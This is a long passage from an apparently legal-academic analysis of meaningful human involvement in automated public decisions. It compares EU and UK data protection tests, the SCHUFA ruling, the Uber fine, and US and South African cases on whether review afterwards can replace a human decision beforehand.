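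If a decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the two mixed cases, people should remain in charge by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. On this scheme, a well-tested platform could decide on Mrs Ratatouille's bonus, with people supervising. The officer who decides on Ms Tramp's licence should not see the kiosk program's output unless the authority has good evidence that it helps.

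An authority that wants people and software to work together would also have to show that they can. It would run experiments, ideally with laypeople first and then with the staff who would use the system, and keep monitoring overrides after launch. None of the 41 policies required such a test in advance. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

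The proposal puts the burden of proof on those who chose the system, as Green thinks it should. But a small town that wants to automate parking permits could hardly run two rounds of experiments, so Green would limit the full procedure to high-stakes uses. Software also changes after approval, so a test of how officials work with one version may not apply to the next, especially if the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. Councillors would also need expert help, because they can judge whether they want a fraud program better than they can judge whether its evaluation was sound.

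### Whether poor performance refutes the duty

A law requiring officials to detect errors would be hard to defend if they could never do so, but the evidence shows only that people often perform badly under the conditions in which researchers or employers placed them. The Allegheny staff and the West Point cadets did better, and several of the worst failures occurred where the overseer lacked information or had little reason to care. This evidence is a strong objection to rules that an official can satisfy just by being present or signing. It is a weaker objection to rules that also guarantee time, independent information and feedback, because few experiments have tested these conditions together. Green himself calls it an open empirical question how far better design can improve oversight, although he doubts that it can remove the problem.

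In the example with 10,000 recommendations, officials who catch 20% of the errors spare 100 people a wrong decision. Whether this justifies their salaries depends on what else the authority could do with the money and on how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn. If the authority used the program only to propose refusals and let officials override it only in the applicant's favour, a mistaken override would cost public money but would deny nobody a benefit. This restriction would also rule out the kind of override that Henan's officials used.

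Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of role for a human in an automated decision, and correcting mistakes belongs to only one of them. An official who is no better than the program at predicting which kiosks will fail can still listen to Ms Tramp and explain the refusal to her. Experiments on accuracy do not measure how well officials do this. However, these other roles cannot justify every oversight rule. If a legislature promised that officials would catch the program's mistakes, listening to people and explaining decisions to them does not fulfil that promise.

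Many oversight rules let an authority use a doubtful program as long as an official can override it. If overrides are unreliable, as Green argues, the authority can't justify using the program by pointing to the override. For a discretionary decision such as the kiosk licence, it would have to let an official decide without the program, which is more human involvement than most of the 41 policies require.

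## When a person's part in the decision is decisive

Most rules on human oversight, written or unwritten, work only if someone can tell an official who decided a case from one who signed what the software had decided. In Ms Tramp's case, the authority can name an officer who refused the kiosk licence. Three legal questions depend on what the officer did between receiving the program's opinion and issuing the refusal: whether Germany's § 35a applies to that refusal, whether an Italian official kept the power to decide, and whether an English officer let a program dictate the answer.

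Data protection law has developed the most detailed tests of whether a person's part in a decision is decisive, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation that can show real human involvement escapes the restriction, so regulators and courts have had to work out what counts as real. Most of their cases concern private companies. An administrative court applying other rules could use different criteria, but it would have few other tests to start from.

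### From a token gesture to a statutory test

In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The organisation's data protection impact assessment, which examines a system's risks, should also record how far people take part in the decision and at what stage.

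The officer's authority and competence to decide differently matter, and so does whether she actually considered the data. If she approves every refusal without reading it, she has no more effect with full power to grant the licence than she would have with none.

A similar statutory test has applied in the United Kingdom since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The same test applies to the police and other law enforcement bodies under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, but only for decisions with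 adverse effects.

Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement and which do not. A minister could therefore declare a three-minute check of benefit refusals to be meaningful, which would settle the question under data protection law without improving the check.

The British regulator set out five criteria in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) A person should:

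- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant information that the decision relied on.

The criteria are still a draft. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming in November.

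The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went into more detail in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft it put out for consultation that March. The draft discusses the official, the technology, the working process and the organisation's responsibility, with questions for each, which the authority stresses are not a checklist. Government bodies, companies and academics were among the respondents, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The authority announced the final guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

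The EDPS defines meaningful oversight differently, as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. An officer who reads every file carefully but makes the decisions slightly worse would meet the guidelines' conditions but not this definition. The EDPS offers its definition as practical advice, not a legal interpretation. The guidelines' approach is easier to apply when deciding whether a person or a program made a decision, because a court can find out what an officer read and could have changed more readily than whether she improves decisions on average.

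### When the score is already the decision

An official can have every power the guidelines require and still leave the outcome to the software. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sent it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that it made no decisions, since the bank chose its own borrowers. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

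The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method if it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a method it did not know.

How strongly the outcome must depend on the score is not entirely clear. A paper published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, summarises the test as whether the decision depends mainly on the score, even if a person makes the final decision. The authentic text of the judgment, which is in German, uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively". In older British guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, the ICO tells organisations to look for the step that "produces or overwhelmingly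 determines" the effect on the person. An officer who gives the program's opinion the most weight among five considerations draws strongly on it, but the opinion does not overwhelmingly determine her decision. British courts can take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court decided the case after the United Kingdom left the EU.

An Austrian ruling suggests that *SCHUFA* also concerns a council that runs its own program, even though such a council could argue that there is no gap because Ms Tramp can ask it about both the program and the refusal. It is the only ruling of this kind here about a public authority. Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to the public employment service's program for assessing job seekers, which the service had called a mere "second opinion". The court sent the case back for a closer examination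 of how much the advisers' decisions depended on the program. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the service must train and instruct its advisers not to adopt the results uncritically, though it attributes the ruling to a lower court.

Under *SCHUFA*, a court looks at how much the score influenced the decision, while under the guidelines it looks at the person's abilities and conduct. The two tests can therefore produce different results. A trained officer with full authority who reads each file but defers to the program may satisfy the guidelines, even though the program's output still counts as the decision under *SCHUFA*. An officer who knows nothing about the program and ignores its output has clearly made the decision herself, although she lacks some of the competence that regulators expect.

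### What the official has to know

"All the relevant data" includes more than the software has used. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, it can include information that the person concerned supplies later, and an official who has no room to judge whether that information matters may not be making a meaningful assessment. The authority's examples are a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud and an address field that is empty because the address is protected. An official who sees only the resulting risk score cannot notice either.

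The British draft is narrower because the ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based". Read literally, this would let an officer comply by rechecking the program's inputs, without considering a fact about Ms Tramp's street that the program does not record. The ICO probably did not intend this, and general administrative law would still require the officer to consider relevant facts, but the Dutch wording is still better for discretionary decisions.

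More data does not always help the official. A program may rely on thousands of data points, more than anyone can take in, and a risk score of 0.5 means little to an official who does not know how the program calculated it or what scores other people received. The Dutch authority warns that showing a score in red can suggest fraud before the official has read anything, and that people tend to hold on to whatever they see first.

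A competent official must understand both the subject and the software. A useful test of subject knowledge in the Dutch draft is whether the official could make the decision without the algorithm. For the software, the draft requires a general understanding of how it produces its results. If one person cannot master both, a team may share the work, for example a licensing officer who knows kiosks and a colleague who knows the program.

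The ICO requires the reviewer to understand the system's logic. This is harder when the program learned from data, because even its makers cannot always list its steps. Read strictly, the requirement would rule out meaningful human involvement in any decision made with such a program. A more workable reading would require the reviewer to know what information the program uses, how often it errs and when it tends to fail. Article 22A's reference to profiling supports some extra strictness because, as the ICO explains, a complex profile is difficult for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

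### Whether the official is free to disagree

Formal authority to override the software can be of little use. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager receives an alert from a monitoring program that an employee is underperforming. He sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown him how to change anything in the system.

Poland's public employment services introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct its output but rarely did. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and saying that they would have to explain themselves.

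The EDPS describes the same reluctance more generally, noting that officials may follow a recommendation because they fear the consequences of rejecting one that later proves right. An official who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the program, but one who wrongly rejects a good recommendation has only her own judgement to defend. An authority that punishes mistakes should therefore expect its officials to follow the software even if they are told that they are free not to.

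The Dutch authority still wants officials' work checked through quality control and feedback, but without punishment for honest mistakes. It admits that even monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm. The organisation's interests can have a similar effect. In another of the authority's examples, a firm that assesses claims for insurers instructs its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A benefits office with a savings target could put its officials under the same pressure without any written instruction.

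The ICO's five criteria do not include penalties or time, although the ICO says the list is not exhaustive. A Polish adviser had the authority to change the outcome, so she might formally meet the British criteria. To decide whether she was really "able to influence" the result, a court would have to consider how her superiors treated people who tried to change outcomes.

The Dutch draft sets no minimum time, because a suitable amount depends on the decision, but arithmetic can sometimes show that an officer had too little. Suppose she has to confirm 60 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves seven and a half minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can read at most 22 of them, so at least 38 applicants receive a refusal that nobody has properly examined. An applicant who obtained these figures would have good evidence that the officer's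 role was token, without having to prove what she was thinking.

### Involvement before the decision takes effect

According to the ICO, the person has to be involved before the authority applies the decision to someone, and while it is still possible to change it. Entering data for the program to process does not count. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In Britain, checking a sample might therefore be enough for procedural fairness, as Ferrari Zumbini suggests, and still leave every unchecked decision solely automated under data protection law.

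The largest penalty in this area concerned timing as well as the absence of human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case arose from complaints by 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

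Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals (Euronext, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million*; the amount is in dollars). Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, the temporary suspensions remain a problem, because losing a week's income is a significant effect on a driver, whether or not somebody reviews the case afterwards.

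Public authorities do something similar to Uber when they use software to select people for fraud checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch authorities may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if they examine the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically and use the selection in a way that lets a person meaningfully assess each case. A later government paper, published on the official website Officiële bekendmakingen, is more precise about timing. It allows selection to have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection must not automatically have other significant effects.

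In benefits cases, for example, a program that refers a file to an official while payments continue has not yet decided anything important. If the program also stops the payments until the official can review the file, it has made a separate decision to suspend them, even if the official reviews the file carefully three weeks later. The authority could still rely on a statute that permits automatic suspension, but not on the later review.

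The form of the algorithm's output also matters. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies several pieces of information from which a teacher draws a conclusion. People tend to have less left to decide when they are given a complete verdict. The authority still accepts that human involvement can be meaningful if a person thoroughly analyses a finished recommendation before the final decision.

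### Proof that somebody considered the case

Because the Dutch authority found no human involvement in Uber's decisions, the fine does not show how much involvement is enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The Court of Appeal disagreed and concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person.

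Uber lost mainly because it could not show what its employees had done, not because the drivers proved that the employees had done nothing. This matters in practice because an applicant hardly ever knows what an official did before signing. The judgments concern a company and its drivers, but if anything the reasoning applies more easily to a public authority, which in many legal systems must already hear people and give reasons.

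The ICO wants organisations to record how the person was involved in each decision. A good note would mention something specific to the applicant and explain why it did or did not matter. "I have considered all the circumstances and agree with the assessment" is poor evidence of involvement, especially if the same sentence appears in hundreds of other files. Even a detailed note proves less than it used to, because software can now write one in seconds. A log of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would help to confirm the note, although it would not prove that the officer had thought about them.

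Public bodies seem to vary in how seriously they take meaningful human involvement. The British regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". It adds that decisions outside the data protection rules on automation may still need human review under other law. For instance, an authority that passes the test in Article 22A may still have failed to make the inquiries that *Tameside* requires.

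### Officials who almost always agree with the software

The sources disagree about what it proves when officials almost always follow the program. In *SCHUFA*, it was central that an insufficient score almost always led to refusal. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate at which officials reject the output as only a starting point for further investigation. The ICO does not include this rate among its five criteria. The EDPS recommends that, where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system operates on its own and build in effective oversight.

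The EDPS illustrates heavy reliance with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS states that they frequently followed the tool, but it quotes only an observation that the scores "guided decisions". Officers can be guided by a score and still use their own judgment, so this is fairly weak evidence that they had stopped deciding.

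Constant agreement, like a low override rate, proves little unless one knows how often the program errs and how many cases the officer reviewed. Suppose that the kiosk program gives bad advice in 2% of cases and that a careful officer would notice every time. The chance that she finds nothing to correct in 50 cases is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so 50 agreements in a row are compatible with careful review. For 300 cases the chance is only about 0.2%, so a record with no overrides strongly suggests that she is not looking, or is not free to act on what she finds. But if the program errs in only one case in a thousand, even a perfect officer has a 74% chance of agreeing 300 times in a row.

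A court seldom knows the program's error rate, so when officials almost always agree with the program, it seems best to require the authority to explain why. The authority could point to good records, or to how officials handled test cases containing planted errors, a method the Dutch draft calls "mystery shopping". If officials catch most of the planted errors, they probably agree with the program in ordinary cases because it is usually right.

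*SCHUFA* is compatible with this approach, though the judgment does not state it explicitly. A refusal depends on a score if a different score would have changed the result. If a bank employee finds three independent reasons to refuse an application and notices that the score is also poor, the refusal does not depend on the score. Banks that refuse almost everyone with an insufficient score probably do not work like this, so the Court had good reason to treat the high refusal rate as evidence that refusals depend on the score.

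### The kiosk licence in four versions

In each version below, the program gives the same negative opinion on Ms Tramp's application and the officer refuses the licence.

1. **Score only.** The officer sees a score and the word "negative", and clicks to confirm. She has no access to the application.
2. **Quick check.** The officer sees the score with a short summary and has four minutes. She may grant the licence, but needs her supervisor's approval to depart from the program.
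3. **Opinion first, then the file.** The officer reads the program's opinion, then the whole application. She has enough time, understands what the program measures and may override it freely. Her note explains why she agrees.
4. **File first.** The officer reads the application and writes down a provisional view before she sees the program's opinion. She then compares the two and decides.

| Version | European guidelines | *SCHUFA* | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Article 22A, as explained by the ICO | EDPS presumption of automation |
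|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Token role | Program decides | Token role | Not meaningful | Applies |
| Quick check | Probably token | Program probably decides | Probably token | Doubtful | Applies |
| Opinion first, then the file | Real role | Depends on the weight of the opinion | Probably real | Meaningful | Depends on reliance |
| File first | Real role | Officer decides, with one exception | Real role | Meaningful | Probably does not apply |

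The score-only version fails every test because the officer has considered none of the relevant data. Even if she is a licensing expert with the power to grant any licence, she can't use her expertise without seeing the application.

The details matter most in the quick check. The officer has some power to change the result, which may be enough for an authority to claim that it meets the British criteria. But four minutes with a summary is hardly enough to consider the relevant data, and the need for approval makes refusing easier than granting. Hotline staff in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores despite needing approval, but they had independent information, whereas this officer has only the program's summary.

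In the third version, the officer has done what the guidelines require, and a British court would probably find her involvement meaningful. She may still have read the application with the refusal already in mind. Under *SCHUFA*, Ms Tramp could still argue that the opinion carried the most weight, particularly if officers in this council almost never grant a licence after a negative opinion. If the officer's note gives grounds that would justify a refusal without the program, the council has a strong answer.

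The council has the best evidence when the officer reads the file first, because her provisional view shows what she thought before the program could influence her. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a similar exercise, which it calls cognitive forcing, to test whether officials have enough room for judgement. But reading the file first does not guarantee that the officer's role is decisive. Suppose her provisional view was to grant the licence and she changed it to a refusal after seeing the program's opinion. If the opinion drew her attention to a fall in passing trade that she had overlooked, she made up her mind again in light of that fact. If her note records only that the score was negative, she let the score change the outcome. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, that second refusal is automated even though a competent person read the whole file.

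The stated facts do not show which version describes Ms Tramp's officer. The refusal refers to the program's opinion and adds a general phrase about the public interest, which fits the first two versions better than the others. If a court followed the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, the authority would have to show that more had happened than the refusal records. If it failed in an EU country, the refusal would count as solely automated and would need one of Article 22's exceptions. In Britain, a solely automated refusal could usually stand if the council provided the required safeguards. But if the program's assessment of her personal circumstances included health data, Article 22B would prohibit such a refusal unless she had explicitly consented or the council met narrow conditions concerning both a substantial public interest and either a contract or legal authority.

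### Choices made before anyone applies

The discussion so far has concentrated on the official at the end of the process, but somebody also chose the program's variables and the score at which it advises against a licence. Suppose the program estimates each kiosk's chance of failing and gives a negative opinion above 60%. Of 1,000 applicants, 150 are above that threshold and another 130 are between 50% and 60%. A manager who lowers the threshold to 50% adds 130 negative opinions with one change to the settings, probably more than an officer reading files would change in years. If Ms Tramp's estimate is 55%, the manager's choice decided whether she got a positive or a negative opinion.

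The ICO does not accept designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, reasoning that design happens long before any decision about a person and cannot directly influence a specific outcome. This goes too far for thresholds, which do determine specific outcomes. But the manager had never heard of Ms Tramp, and so could not take account of anything particular to her. Even with the power to change her result, the manager lacked the information that a decisive role requires.

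The ICO makes an exception for simple rules that a person has fixed in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts and its system rejects the others, a person made the decision and the system merely applied it. A platform that assesses someone's rental history and behaviour to judge whether they are a suitable tenant makes a decision of its own. The restaurant bonus falls between these examples. Comparing a fall in turnover with a limit of one third looks like applying a rule, so the refusal Mrs Ratatouille received might not be a decision by the system, and the rules on solely automated decisions, including their safeguards, would then not protect her.

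That result would be hard to defend if she mistyped her turnover. The people who wrote the rule decided only that restaurants with small losses should get nothing, so if her losses were in fact large, nobody decided to refuse her. The EDPS avoids this difficulty by including rule-based programs in its definition of automated decision-making systems. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also includes them, and adds that human intervention is generally easier to organise for them than for machine learning. Their approach seems safer for benefits, though the British regulator may still change its draft.

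When an earlier choice settles the outcome, the same criteria can help identify who made it. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades as a result. An external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so its members could not have had a decisive role, whatever their statistical expertise. Whoever chose the method had the power, and could have tested its effects on disadvantaged schools before using it.

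For a bound decision with reliable data, a well-informed choice of this kind can be the decisive human role, much as Austria's Constitutional Court accepted approval of a predictable program instead of each printout. For the kiosk licence, the choice can only be part of that role. The threshold may also limit what the officer does later. If the council expects her to refuse every application above 60%, she has no decision to make, even if she reads Ms Tramp's file first, understands the program perfectly and has ample time.

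## Whether review afterwards can replace a person beforehand

Suppose no official had a decisive role in refusing Ms Tramp's kiosk licence. The council could still offer her a review by someone with the time and authority to reach a different result. Many laws rely on such reviews because having an official study every file costs far more. It matters whether a person looks at the case before or after the decision takes effect, and whether this happens in every case or only if the applicant asks. A benefits office could, for example, announce that it will stop someone's payments next month and have an official examine the file before then, but only if the recipient objects.

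### The right to be heard

Most legal systems let people state their side before an authority decides against them, at least when the decision takes something away from them. This is pointless unless what they say can change the result, so somebody has to consider it. The bonus platform could not consider objections that did not fit its fields, because it did not accept them. Some lawyers conclude that a right to be heard implies a person who can listen. This argument has an advantage over the one based on the duty to give reasons, because templates written in advance cannot answer an objection that nobody foresaw.

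French law has a rule of this kind. Before an authority imposes a penalty or withdraws a licence, it must let the person affected submit written observations, and oral ones on request. French lawyers take this to mean that a human must assess them. But the general rule does not apply when the authority is deciding on a person's own application, so neither Mrs Ratatouille nor Ms Tramp could rely on it.

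Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, argues that an appeal does not make up for the lack of a person at the start. In all but the most trivial or routine disputes with government, he thinks due process should let people explain their case to a person, receive a judgement from a human decision-maker, get an explanation and appeal. He imagines a machine-learning program ending someone's disability benefit, and thinks this would offend her dignity even if she could apply again, because a person should make such a serious decision.

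Pasquale concedes that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has decided whether a human must conduct the hearing. He infers the requirement from the fact that all the case law arose between humans. This is fairly weak evidence, since the judges had no alternative to consider. He also cites *Morgan v. United States* (1936) for the rule that whoever hears a case must decide it. The Supreme Court's wording was the reverse, "the one who decides must hear", and it allowed subordinates to collect and analyse the evidence. That rule excludes a program only if a program cannot hear, which is the point in dispute. The assumption that it cannot is harder to make now than in 2021, because language models can now respond to objections.

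His philosophical argument is stronger. Following the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, he argues that judgement in a democracy should be "role-reversible", meaning that those who judge others should be exposed to the same kind of judgement themselves. A program cannot meet this condition, however accurately it decides, because it has no income to lose. This supports having a human judge, but it does not show that the person must be involved before the decision, since an official who reviews a refusal on appeal is as exposed to such judgements as one who reads the file beforehand.

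Those who think a human appeal on request is enough can point out that most refusals are correct and many applicants know it. An official who reads only disputed files has more time for each and can use the applicant's objection to decide where to look. Even Pasquale accepts such an appeal for fishing licences and red-light fines. The disagreement is therefore mainly about more important decisions, which American courts have considered for over fifty years.

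### *Goldberg v. Kelly*

The US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient before recommending to a supervisor that the payments end. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed too, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could then request a full hearing before an independent officer and, if successful, received all the missed payments.

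Up to three people therefore looked at a case before the city stopped payments, and a proper hearing was available afterwards. The Supreme Court still held that the procedure violated due process, because recipients could not speak to the official who decided. Many could not write effectively, and a written statement did not let them adapt their argument to what the official seemed to consider important. The caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could not be trusted to present their side. The Court required an oral hearing before the payments stopped, with an impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the original decision and a chance to question opposing witnesses.

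A hearing after payments had stopped came too late because people on welfare have nothing else to live on while they wait. New York had argued that holding hearings only afterwards saved money, since most recipients accept the end of their payments without a challenge. The Court thought recipients' need for uninterrupted support clearly outweighed the savings. It also quoted an observation that an appeal takes "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have." Justice Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing and would be unlikely to get the money back.

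Arguments that a person must be involved beforehand often start from *Goldberg*, which supports them on timing. But the ruling requires a hearing only if the recipient wants one, and leaves undisputed cases to the ordinary procedure. An authority could arguably send fully automated notices and still comply, provided that payments continued until a person had heard everyone who objected. The ruling also concerns benefits that people already receive. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection, so the ruling might not help Mrs Ratatouille.

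### *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided six years later, the government was the winner, and George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing beforehand. Each of the three considerations in the Court's balancing test came out differently than in *Goldberg*:

- **Private interest.** Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court assumed that a recipient would more often have other income, or could apply for welfare.
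- **Risk of error.** The decision relied mainly on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing. Eldridge had also received a summary of the evidence in advance and a chance to respond to it.
- **Public cost.** The government would have to hold more hearings and pay benefits in the meantime, which it could seldom recover.

The first of these assumptions was doubtful in Eldridge's own case. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. The majority acknowledged that more than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing, but said that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

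*Mathews* does not mean that later review is always enough, because Eldridge also had protections before his benefits stopped. A team including a physician had assessed him, and he could respond to its tentative findings. A fully automated system that gives no advance notice provides much less protection. Anyone defending such a system under *Mathews* has to show that its decisions are at least as reliable without those steps.

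### Care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American cases about home care tested how much an appeal helps when a formula has made the decision. In Arkansas, nurses used to judge how many hours of help a disabled person needed. From 2016, they entered answers to a questionnaire, and an algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers led by Kevin De Liban challenged the system and discovered that it handled cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly. De Liban later co-wrote the recommendations on staffing benefit reviews in *Rethinking the Loop*.

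In *Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the system because the state had not properly told the public about the change when it made the rule. A trial judge struck the rule down in 2018. Neither court held that a nurse had to decide. But the case illustrates a limit of appeals. If the algorithm is itself the rule, a reviewer can correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire but has no power to ask whether 32 hours are enough.

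Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, claiming it was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the state's notices did not explain budget cuts well enough for people to contest them. The trial judge found in 2016 that the formula violated due process because it was too unreliable. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula. The judge also found the appeal process inadequate for people who had nobody to help them.

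Under the Idaho ruling, as under *Goldberg*, the value of a review depends on who has to use it. The ruling also went beyond a right to appeal by requiring the state to repair the formula for everyone. But it does not support requiring a person in each case, and a reliable formula with clear notices and help with appeals might well have satisfied the judge.

### Technological due process

Citron (2008) predicted much of this in *Technological Due Process*, which described how automation damages hearings before they begin. Colorado's benefits system issued denials that read "Eligibility Denied" and gave no reason, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its medical benefits in six months. People who cannot tell what the agency has decided, or why, are less likely to ask for a hearing and less able to argue their case at one. Many systems also kept no record of the facts and rules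 behind a decision, so hearing officers had nothing to check. Hearing officers also tend to presume that computers are right, much like the officials who work with them beforehand.

She also thought the *Mathews* test works badly for software. Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to work out why a program refuses people, and the claimant has lost $1,500. No court would consider the expense proportionate. But if the expert finds a fault that has affected 4,000 people, the report is worth up to $6 million. A judge who looks at one claimant will not see that paying for the report once can benefit all of them. This is more an objection to how judges apply the test than to the test itself, since the Supreme Court in *Mathews* told them to consider cases in general.

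Citron wanted more than a second decision by an official, because workers in the systems she studied had reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions and vast numbers were still wrong. She proposed that agencies keep audit trails, test their software and teach hearing officers that it makes mistakes. Hearing officers would also have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision. This would make later review much better, but only for people who reach a hearing, so she combined it with quality control that does not depend on complaints.

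### Human review in British and French law

British data protection law largely relies on review on request. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must inform the person about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. None of this has to happen before the decision takes effect, and the decision is not suspended in the meantime. Article 22C does not require the reviewer to be independent of whoever runs the system or specify how thorough the intervention must be. However, if the reviewer only repeats the software's result, the outcome is arguably another solely automated decision under Article 22A's test of meaningful involvement.

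The duty to inform matters most for take-up, because people who do not know that software made the decision will not ask for a person to review it. A general statement on a website that the council "may use automated tools" would be a poor way to inform them.

In France, an authority may refuse an application by a fully automated decision, but it may not rely on the algorithm alone when it answers an administrative appeal. The Constitutional Council relied partly on the right to such an appeal when it accepted fully automated administrative decisions in 2018. This is perhaps the clearest legal statement of the view that human review afterwards can replace a person beforehand, although the Council did not treat the appeal as sufficient by itself and also relied on the authority's duty to explain the algorithm.

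### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how little an appeal may achieve if the reviewer can consider only the data the software used. The grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with almost no income. People could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency then checked their names against government databases and asked their banks whether more than R624 had come into their accounts that month. A loan, a gift or money held for a relative counted as income. Rejected applicants had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints, but the regulations did not let applicants submit new evidence.

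Applicants could formally request an appeal to a person, but the tribunal could not consider new evidence, so one applicant could not prove that R700 in her account had come from her brother to buy school uniforms. In January 2025, the High Court of South Africa declared the ban on new evidence unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), along with the online-only application and the regulations behind the database and bank checks. Judge Twala called the bank check, "which is fully automated", unfair and unreasonable. He also decided that only regular income should count.

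The state had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. The National Treasury argued that the automated checks could stay because a wider appeal would correct any wrongful exclusions. The High Court did not accept this. In discussing the online application, Twala observed that even with a broader appeal, the delay between applying and appealing would be "inordinate" and harm applicants. A correct decision in several months is a poor substitute for an immediate one when the applicant has no money for food, as in *Goldberg*.

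Twala did not order the agency to have a person decide each application, and he criticised the regulations for letting officials resolve conflicts between the two checks without guidance. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), takes the ruling to mean that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves but need monitoring. Twala mainly objected that the checks measured the wrong thing and kept eligible people out, in his view to save money. An official applying the same definition of income by hand would have made the same mistakes.

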